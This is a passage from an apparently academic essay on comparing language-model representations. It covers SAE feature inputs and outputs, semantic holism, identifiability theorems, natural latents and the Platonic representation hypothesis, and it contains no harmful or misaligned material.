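The output test relates a feature to tokens, and the other two tests relate it to the rest of the network. Passing all four tests is neither sufficient nor necessary for two features to refer to the same thing. A copy of model A on Twin Earth, trained on text that matches ours word for word, would have a "water" feature that passes all four tests against the original. If these features refer at all, however, one presumably refers to H₂O and the other to the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes. Conversely, a "Hesperus" feature and a "Phosphorus" feature might respond to different passages and promote different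 words while both refer to Venus.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, observes that it is hard to find anything in language models' meaning spaces that corresponds to a relation between a word and the world. Some philosophers think this raises a grounding problem, because the models appear to capture only how words relate to other words. The four tests do not solve this problem.

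### Evidence that the two sides come apart

Several studies show that a feature's inputs do not reliably predict its effects, even within a single model, so researchers cannot test only the inputs and assume the effects.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds mainly to sentences about business and competition, but promotes words about war when amplified. Looking at only its inputs or only its outputs would suggest the wrong label, while looking at both shows that it belongs with phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

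To study such cases, they had one language model describe features of several others, including Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 small. It based some descriptions on the passages that activated a feature most. It based others on the tokens that the feature promoted, either when the researchers amplified it or when they multiplied its direction by the matrix that the model uses to produce logits. They then tested every description on both sides:

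- For the input side, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average.
- For the output side, the model continued some open-ended prompts three times, once with this feature amplified and twice with random other features amplified. A judge, also a language model, had to pick the texts that fitted the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

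Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge in the output test picked the right texts for 49.2 per cent of descriptions based on passages, and for 56.5 and 54.9 per cent of the two kinds based on tokens. This gap is modest, but other comparisons gave gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. The input test is lenient, since a small difference in average activation is enough to pass.

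They also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. For another 23 per cent, the output description was more general than the input description, and for 13 per cent the two had no clear relation.

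Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored a feature's input and output sides without written descriptions. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens to which its direction would give the highest logits if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen topic. The output score measures how much steering by amplifying the feature raises the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list after the words "In my experience,".

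The sample contained 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 2,600 from the smaller and 4,200 from the larger. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 became active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.822 but an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

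The input score compares what activates a feature with what the feature promotes, so a feature that was active on "brown" and promoted "hair" would score 0 even if what activated it was clear. A language model has to predict the next token, which is seldom the same as the current one, so late features should often promote different tokens from those that activate them. A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. When the researchers strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature acted through later layers, so a test of the output side should use the changes that occur in the output as well as the list of tokens read from the feature's direction.

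This difference affects how well steering works. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues got better results after discarding features with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but on this benchmark that figure is relative to lower scores published earlier. In their own runs on the larger model, the strictest filter produced smaller gains, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing features only by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

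A more recent study asks whether the two sides differ in meaning as well as in tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an automated agent to describe what activates a feature, what it promotes and how the two are connected. Of 250 features from the smaller Gemma-2 model, 215 had well-supported descriptions on both sides. The researchers sorted these with help from a language model:

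| Relation | Share | Example of input | Example of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same core concept | About 29% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | About 7% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The exact shares depend on how strictly one judges whether what a feature responds to matches what it promotes. Liu and colleagues count a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading" as different but connected, though a looser standard might count it as a match because both sides concern trucking. This strictness may partly explain why they find fewer matches than the 41 per cent in the earlier study. Both studies find that the two sides often differ in Gemma-2, but neither shows how often they differ in other model families.

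The output side can also vary with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), researchers steered a model as it completed "An example for a bird is". They expected "pigeon", but the model answered "American Robin" at all three steering strengths. Comparing output sides therefore requires using the same prompts for both models, and a match on one set of prompts may not hold on another.

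### Which parts depend on the rest of the network

Margolis and Laurence object that a unit changes with the concepts in it. This objection largely doesn't apply to the input side, because a unit such as "active on passages 3, 4 and 6" contains no other feature of the model, and the passages themselves are a fixed point of reference.

The output side is nearly as secure, because spelling identifies tokens independently of either model. But A and B may divide text differently. For example, "Twitter" could be one token in A and two in B. Researchers would then have to compare only the tokens both models share, or longer pieces of text.

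A relational profile is less independent. Suppose a researcher has matched three features of A with three of B, and finds these similarities:

| Matched features | Similarity to a in A | Similarity to b in B |
|---|---|---|
| "feather" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "nest" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "app" | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The two columns have a correlation of about −0.82, so a and b seem to occupy quite different positions. But with so few features, one wrong match can reverse the result. If she had matched A's "app" feature with B's "tax" feature, whose similarity to b is 0.1, the correlation would be above 0.99. She can't check the matches using relational profiles alone, because each profile depends on the other matches, which is the regress that Margolis and Laurence described.

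Researchers can stop the regress by first matching features in some other way. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares two Gemma-2 models of different sizes by pairing features whose activations correlate, then comparing the relations among them. The whole comparison therefore depends on the shared inputs. As with Lormand's atomic units, the stability comes from the part that is not holistic, but a researcher who only wants to compare two models can accept that.

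Causal role depends on the rest of the network in a similar way. Earlier features drive a, and a drives later ones, so showing that b has the same role would require matching those features too, and then the features that drive them. The chain ends only at the model's input and output text. A replacement test avoids matching every step by using the final output, but it still needs a map between activation spaces, which researchers would normally fit using the activations that shared inputs produce.

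The comparison therefore depends largely on shared inputs. Two models trained from different seeds on English text are the easiest case, because researchers can give both the same passages, divided into the same tokens. If the models' vocabularies differ, researchers can still compare one number per passage, such as the feature's highest activation.

The difficulty returns when the models can't take the same inputs. To compare an English model with a French one, a researcher might give each the same sentences in its own language. But someone must first judge that the translations mean the same thing, and the comparison was meant to settle that kind of question. Comparing a vision model with a language model by pairing photographs with captions requires a similar judgement. Even identical text can differ in meaning between languages, since "gift" means "present" in English and "poison" in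 German.

A list of the inputs that activate a feature may be incomplete even when its entries are not in dispute. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their sample of text activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29 per cent of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead in this sense. They then wrote new prompts using the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9.1 per cent of those tested in MLP layers. Two such features could not have been compared by correlating their activations on the original sample.

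### Whether word meanings are made of features

Features might be more basic than words, though so far they have been treated much like words, with neighbours and uses of their own. On what Grindrod calls the feature composition view, the meaning of "king" in a language model would consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each present to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model would remove the feature ferocious from the meaning of "lion" and add cuddly. Two models could then share a word's meaning by sharing its basic features, even if their other words had different meanings. These features would be the atomic units that Lormand mentioned in his footnote.

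Grindrod takes the view seriously because it could undermine the holistic picture that he and his colleagues had drawn from language models. He claims only that this picture is built into how the models work, not that it must be true of human language.

One argument for the composition view is that an SAE rebuilds each activation vector by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, some strips would be interchangeable, and we could rebuild the words from a stock of strips. The strips would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings. Likewise, adding features can reproduce a vector without each feature being part of what the vector means.

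In an SAE that Grindrod examines for a small one-layer model, four features respond noticeably to "growing" in a sentence from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs involving the body. Together they capture something of the word's role in the sentence, but the "grow" feature supplies almost all of its core meaning. The features hardly break growing down into simpler ideas, and Grindrod chose the example because it was unusually clean. A random sample from Gemma-2 includes features for salt, air conditioning and the phrase "working on". The largest SAEs he discusses have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words to analyse. Training an SAE to use few features at a time also favours specific features over general ones.

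Grindrod also considers an older objection from Fodor. If being coloured is part of the meaning of "red", then removing it should leave a remainder that distinguishes red from other colours. But it is hard to see how anything could have that remainder without being coloured, so "coloured" seems to add nothing as a separate part. Features that come in degrees are also puzzling, because it is unclear what it would mean to halve the royalty in "king". Grindrod leaves these problems open and bases his argument on what the features are like.

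Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that both belong to one network in which units more similar in meaning have stronger connections. He notes that similar features lie close together in activation space. The case against features as building blocks is persuasive for current SAEs. The case for holism is weaker, because an atomist could expect the same arrangement: even if each feature got its meaning separately, from its own causal relations to text or to the world, features with similar meanings might still lie close together because similar causes activate them. Grindrod also remarks that the way researchers build SAEs suggests a form of atomism. They produce a flat dictionary and label each entry by itself, with little to show how the entries are related.

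His own worry about the holistic picture is that features may not be countable. A feature is a direction in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two features. If every direction counts as a feature, there are infinitely many, and they are hard to describe as nodes in a network. The relational test would also be hard to apply, because a feature would have arbitrarily close neighbours and no definite list of the nearest.

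Grindrod answers that meaning seems to be at least partly discrete, even if the space is not. We would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or even between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features lie close together. This is plausible, but it relies on our intuitions about which meanings are possible, and a model might draw distinctions that we don't. Researchers could test the input and output sides of the direction halfway between two features.

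### Features without a label, and knowledge without a feature

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) raises doubts that apply whether or not features are the building blocks of meaning. He wrote the essay while working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, but presented its arguments as his own views. He thinks there is good evidence for a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many things as directions, but he doubts the strong version. He also questions the separate assumption that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation.

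His example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a definite job, but it needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and understanding it requires understanding the program. If a network contained such a variable, tests on the input and output sides might find nothing a person could label. The informative part would be its causal role, which is one of the parts that depend on the rest of the network.

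Smith, borrowing from Wittgenstein, suggests that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. When he looked at the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset, many seemed to have a narrower role. But they still tracked singular and plural within the relative-clause computation, so he does not conclude that the narrower description is the true one. So two models might share a feature's role in one kind of sentence and not in another, much as Bilgrami's speakers share a content on one occasion only.

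Counting features can also mislead. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE might learn a dictionary with a separate entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle". Few of these entries would match those in a six-entry dictionary, even though both dictionaries describe the same network.

Smith's most far-reaching doubt is about tacit representation, an idea he takes from Daniel Dennett. A system's behavior can reflect knowledge that no separate part of the system represents. A chess program might reliably move its knights correctly because many small processes work together, with no feature for the rule. AlphaZero, a program that examines many possible continuations before it moves, might prefer a move after searching 200 moves deep without representing the reasons for it anywhere in particular. These are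 possibilities, not findings about language models, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like AlphaZero's in their weights. But if some of a model's knowledge is tacit, comparing features won't reveal it, and researchers could find out whether two models share it only by comparing their behavior.

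## What has been proved about agreement between models

Several theorems show how the internal representations of two models must be related if the models give the same, or nearly the same, outputs. These theorems belong to identifiability theory, the study of whether unlimited data would determine what a model has learned. Renumbering a network's neurons doesn't change its outputs, so data cannot determine its individual weights. Theorists therefore ask whether data determine the network's representations, apart from a simple transformation such as a rotation.

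### Equal outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about a large family of models. In a language model of this family, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The network turns x into a vector f(x) with M entries, which is the activation vector just before its final linear step. It also has a vector g(y) of the same length for each token. The product f(x)ᵀg(y) is the token's logit, and the token's probability is

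p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form. So do many image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens.

Suppose that models A and B give every token the same probability after every text. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

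The right-hand side is the same for both models. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the M entries of f(x). The diversity condition requires M of the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) to be linearly independent, so that their equations determine every entry. This takes at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has M = 768 and about 50,000 tokens.

Let L_A and L_B be the matrices whose columns are the M difference vectors of models A and B. Then L_Aᵀf_A(x) = L_Bᵀf_B(x), so f_B(x) = Tf_A(x), where T = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹L_Aᵀ. The matrix T is invertible and is the same for every text, so the two models' representations agree up to an invertible linear map.

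A small example shows how much such a map can change. Suppose that A and B have vectors with two entries and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Item | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about a sparrow | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Passage about an eagle | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Passage about a bat | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Token "feather" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Token "hunts" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Token "the" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

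The map T turns each passage vector (a, b) in A into (a + b, b) in B. After the eagle passage, the logit of "feather" is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 in A and 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3 in B. All the other logits match too, so the models always make the same predictions.

This map preserves linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a vector's entries. In A, the first entry separates the birds from the bat, with values of 2, 3 and 0. In B, the first entry minus the second gives the same values. Every other weighted sum in A also has a counterpart in B.

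Models A and B always make the same predictions, but the distances between passages differ. In A, the sparrow passage is about 1.41 from the eagle passage and 2.24 from the bat passage. In B, these two distances are swapped, so the sparrow passage is closer to the bat passage. The eagle and bat passages are 3 apart in both models. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between the two sets of distances is only about 0.46.

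Moving along the second axis raises only the logit of "hunts" in A, but in B it also lowers the logit of "feather". Raising "hunts" alone in B requires moving along (1, 1), while reading its logit still uses (0, 1). A single direction in A thus has two counterparts in B, one for changing the logit and one for reading it. The theorem also provides counterparts for every direction in A, whether or not that direction represents anything, so it cannot show which directions are features.

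Real models do not have identical outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested whether the models' representations still approach this kind of agreement. They measured agreement with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the two have no linear relation. For pairs of networks trained on parts of images, the correlation rose with more data and with more hidden units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing each model's vectors to the directions in which they varied most. The models' last hidden layers were more alike than the three earlier layers examined. This fits the theorem, but the theorem as proved does not cover these models, because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

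### Nearly equal outputs

Whether models with nearly equal outputs have nearly equivalent representations depends on how one measures the difference in outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the outcomes, weighted by p, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to each outcome. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map brings their representations close together.

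The reason is that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose that after some text the models assign these probabilities:

| Token | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| "wing" | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| "feather" | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| "tax" | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The KL divergence between A and B is only about 0.0018, but A gives "feather" nine times the probability of "tax", and B does the reverse. This can reflect a large difference in how the models arrange these words.

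The proof starts with a model in which all the token vectors have the same length ρ and the inputs are grouped around the vectors of their correct tokens. A second model has the same groups arranged differently, so tokens that are neighbours in one model are far apart in the other. As ρ grows, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same correct tokens, and the arrangement hardly affects the probabilities. When Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

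They found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network, and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal despite their similar performance. The networks also had to represent the ten classes with two-dimensional vectors, which may make such rearrangements more likely than in large models. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

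To guarantee similarity, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance based on log-probabilities. For each label, they rescale the log-probabilities in both models, subtract one from the other, and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. They do the same with labels and inputs exchanged, and the distance depends mainly on the worst case. If the distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector. For vectors with 768 entries, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be useful.

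A follow-up by largely the same researchers uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each model's logits so that they average zero for each input, then take the root of the mean squared distance between the two models' logit vectors. In the example with "wing", "feather" and "tax", this distance is about 3.1. If d is the distance, the mean canonical correlation is at least

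1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions available to them. A direction that hardly affects the logits therefore weakens the guarantee. They also prove that if one model linearly encodes a concept, a readout from the other can recover it with an error that shrinks as d does.

If neither model gives any token a probability below some minimum τ, a small KL divergence does limit d, because d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But this limit is very loose. In the three-token example, the limit on d² is nearly 6,000, while the actual value is about 9.7.

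Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical difference by training student networks to copy a teacher's outputs. One experiment used artificial images of birds from 33 classes, and the teacher had also learned 33 attributes, such as crest colours. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear readouts from their representations identified the attributes hardly better than chance. For students trained on a version of the logit distance, the readouts' accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. The first students may still have represented the attributes in nonlinear form. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of small probabilities.

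### Earlier layers

These results concern the last layer, but interpretability researchers often look for features in earlier layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to those layers. Its theorem assumes that two networks have the same outputs, and that the part of each network after the chosen layer stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is small, the distances within each layer nearly match those among the shared outputs. The two layers then have nearly the same distances, so one is close to a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other.

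The possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²). This is 0 if L = 0 but about 0.46 if L = 0.1, so even a ten per cent distortion weakens the conclusion considerably. In the sparrow example, the two models' distances can disagree because B's final step distorts distances. Nelson and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to test, though they cite evidence that common training techniques push networks towards it. Where the assumption holds, it justifies comparing tables of distances, whereas linear identifiability does not.

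For two independently trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, the best linear map between their representations left an average error of 0.131, as a share of the diameter of the representation space. The best rigid map, which preserves shape, left an error of 0.150. For one pair of independently trained masked autoencoders, image models that learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, the error was 0.036 with the linear map and 0.109 with the rigid one. The language models therefore agree to some extent, but far from exactly.

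Nelson and colleagues then tried to find the same axes in both models with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. They applied it to each model separately, then had to match only the order and signs of the axes. For Pythia, this achieved 25 per cent of the improvement that a rigid map gives over reordering the original axes, and for the autoencoders, 59 per cent. If Pythia has privileged axes, this method recovered them only in part.

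Perfect agreement would not show that two models represent the world correctly. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that training gives consistent representations, from structural identifiability, which means that those representations match the factors that produced the data. Two models might both represent the style of field guides rather than birds. To prove structural identifiability, they assume that independent factors produced the data through a process that nearly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. It is hard to see how anyone could check the first assumption for English text.

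### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes no assumptions about architecture. It starts from the problem, made famous by Quine, that two theories can make the same predictions with quite different internal structures. In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, which the agent does not observe directly. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may use different latents and disagree about other things.

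Two conditions make a latent natural:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so it accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same parrot against unrelated backgrounds, with only the parrot's colour in common. The colour is a natural latent because either photograph reveals it and nothing else connects them. Alice's latent is the colour alone, while Bob's might combine the colour with the first background. Alice could recover the colour from Bob's latent by ignoring the background, but Bob could not recover the background from hers.

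The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The proof is short in the exact case, where the redundant latent R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the mediating latent, so R is independent of itself given that latent. Only a constant is independent of itself, so the mediating latent determines R. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another algebraic proof in place of the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use.

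It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent that Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is natural if it satisfies mediation and is a function of every mediating latent Bob might use. Bob could always use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

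A latent can rarely be determined with certainty from observations, so the theorem also has an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats this with the same coin. She considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority in the first batch is only approximately redundant, because it can't always be determined from the second batch. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

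By the theorem, the uncertainty left about the first majority once the bias is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The same limit applies if Bob describes the coin by its shape and weight instead, as long as he makes the same predictions and the flips are independent given his description.

Small errors in mediation or redundancy therefore do little harm, but small errors in agreement can do more harm. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter acknowledges that the theory is not robust to approximate agreement about the observations. For example, suppose that X₁ is a random string of a million bits. Alice thinks X₂ is a copy of X₁, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it is an unrelated random string. Bob's probabilities are reversed. Alice's latent is the whole string and Bob's is empty, and each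 satisfies both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits. In general, therefore, the difference between two agents' latents has no limit proportional to the divergence. Fifty bits is still a serious disagreement, so the example does not rule out other guarantees for agents who agree much more closely.

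Whether the theorem applies to a concept like "bird" depends on the observations. Two passages from a field guide may share a style and a region as well as a subject, so knowing that both are about birds would not make them independent. The subject is then not a natural latent, although it may still be redundant if each passage reveals it. In that case, a model with a latent that accounts for everything the passages share must contain the information that they are about birds. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations account for everything such passages share, and a single feature probably does not.

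### What a holist can accept

A holist could accept linear identifiability without giving up holism. One can apply Field's probabilistic test for sameness of role to two language models with the same vocabulary, though not to two people, by comparing the probabilities the models assign to the same tokens after the same texts. If models A and B always assign the same probabilities, they already have the same role by Field's test. The theorem shows that their vehicles can still differ, which a holist need not deny.

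The results on nearly equal outputs bear more directly on instability. Two models can have completely different arrangements of representations even when the KL divergence between their outputs is tiny, as a radical holist might expect. But if their logits are close enough, their linear structure can differ only slightly. This supports the reply that holistic contents can be similar without being identical, at least for models with close logits.

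Natural latents are the greatest challenge to strict holism because they show that a difference in some beliefs does not have to spread to all the others. Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂ for Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever else they disagree about. But the theorem assumes that they observe the same two variables and divide the world into them in the same way. It holds these variables fixed, much as linear identifiability holds tokens fixed, and a holist can ask what gives Alice and Bob the same understanding of them.

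Being able to recover information from a system is also a weak form of sharing it. Bob's latent may be the first photograph itself, from which Alice can work out the parrot's colour. By that standard, a camera that stores the photograph shares her concept of the colour. Testing whether the colour plays a causal role in Bob's model requires intervening on the model.

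## Comparing whole representation spaces in large models

The theorems about agreement apply to models with the same or nearly the same outputs. A vision model and a language model have no outputs in common and learn from different data, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks all learned from one list of samples. If their representation spaces still agree, then models can arrange their concepts alike even when much of their collateral information differs.

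### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. Under the hypothesis, images and text are like those shadows, and larger models recover more of the world that produces them.

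Huh and colleagues derive a version of this claim for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. They consider models that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. For such a model, the ideal similarity between observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

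Suppose sparrows and nests occur together four times as often as chance would predict. Their similarity is then log 4 both in a model that learns from pictures and in one that learns from sentences, because both kinds of data record the same events. The two models therefore end up with the same table of similarities. The derivation fails when pictures and sentences carry different information. Huh and colleagues mention a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to put into a picture.

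To test the hypothesis on real models, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They then calculated a mutual nearest-neighbour score:

1. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the closest vectors in the vision model.
2. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the closest vectors in the language model.
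3. Count how many of the ten pictures belong to the ten captions, and divide by ten.
4. Average the results over all 1,024 pictures.

The comparison relies on pictures paired with captions. Since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, Huh and colleagues compared many pairs of layers and reported the highest score.

A score of 1 would mean every picture has the same ten neighbours as its caption. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Scores were higher for language models that predicted text better and for more detailed captions. CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures, scored higher than other vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another.

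Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared all the distances, but found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Ignoring those relations is sensible for many purposes, but a strict holist counts them too.

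### Correcting for chance and model size

The highest score across layers tends to rise with the number of layers compared, so deeper models can appear to agree more even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for this effect of depth and for an effect of width in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Width affects CKA because it gives unrelated vectors a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. The chance level of the neighbour score depends only on the number of neighbours and items.

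Their correction breaks the link between the two models on purpose. They shuffle the items so that each picture has a random caption, recalculate the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. The threshold t is a score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed. An observed score s then becomes

(s − t)/(1 − t),

or 0 if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32 becomes 0.08/0.68, or about 0.12.

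Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the Wikipedia pictures. They then measured how closely each score followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one space fits another after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
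| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in the measures that use all pairs became much weaker but did not disappear, with a correlation of 0.45. The trend in the neighbour score remained. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that focuses on nearby items, and found no agreement after correction. Two models may therefore both place a picture of a wren among the nearest to a picture of a sparrow, but at different distances.

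The Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are represented near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same distances between inputs must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

### Neighbours or distances

Unlike CKA, the neighbour score considers only nearby items and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second difference matters more. Showing this required a measure that covers the whole space but still ignores exact distances.

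You et al. compared models using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance after the same correction for depth and width, and scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that agreement between models about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

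They then required the distances to agree as well. Each shared neighbour or link received a weight of exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the corresponding distances in the two models, adjusted for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10 per cent | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
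| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because the weights can only reduce them. For both measures, the rise in scores with model size also weakened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself.

The tree is less global than it appears, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as a neighbour score that uses one neighbour instead of ten. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

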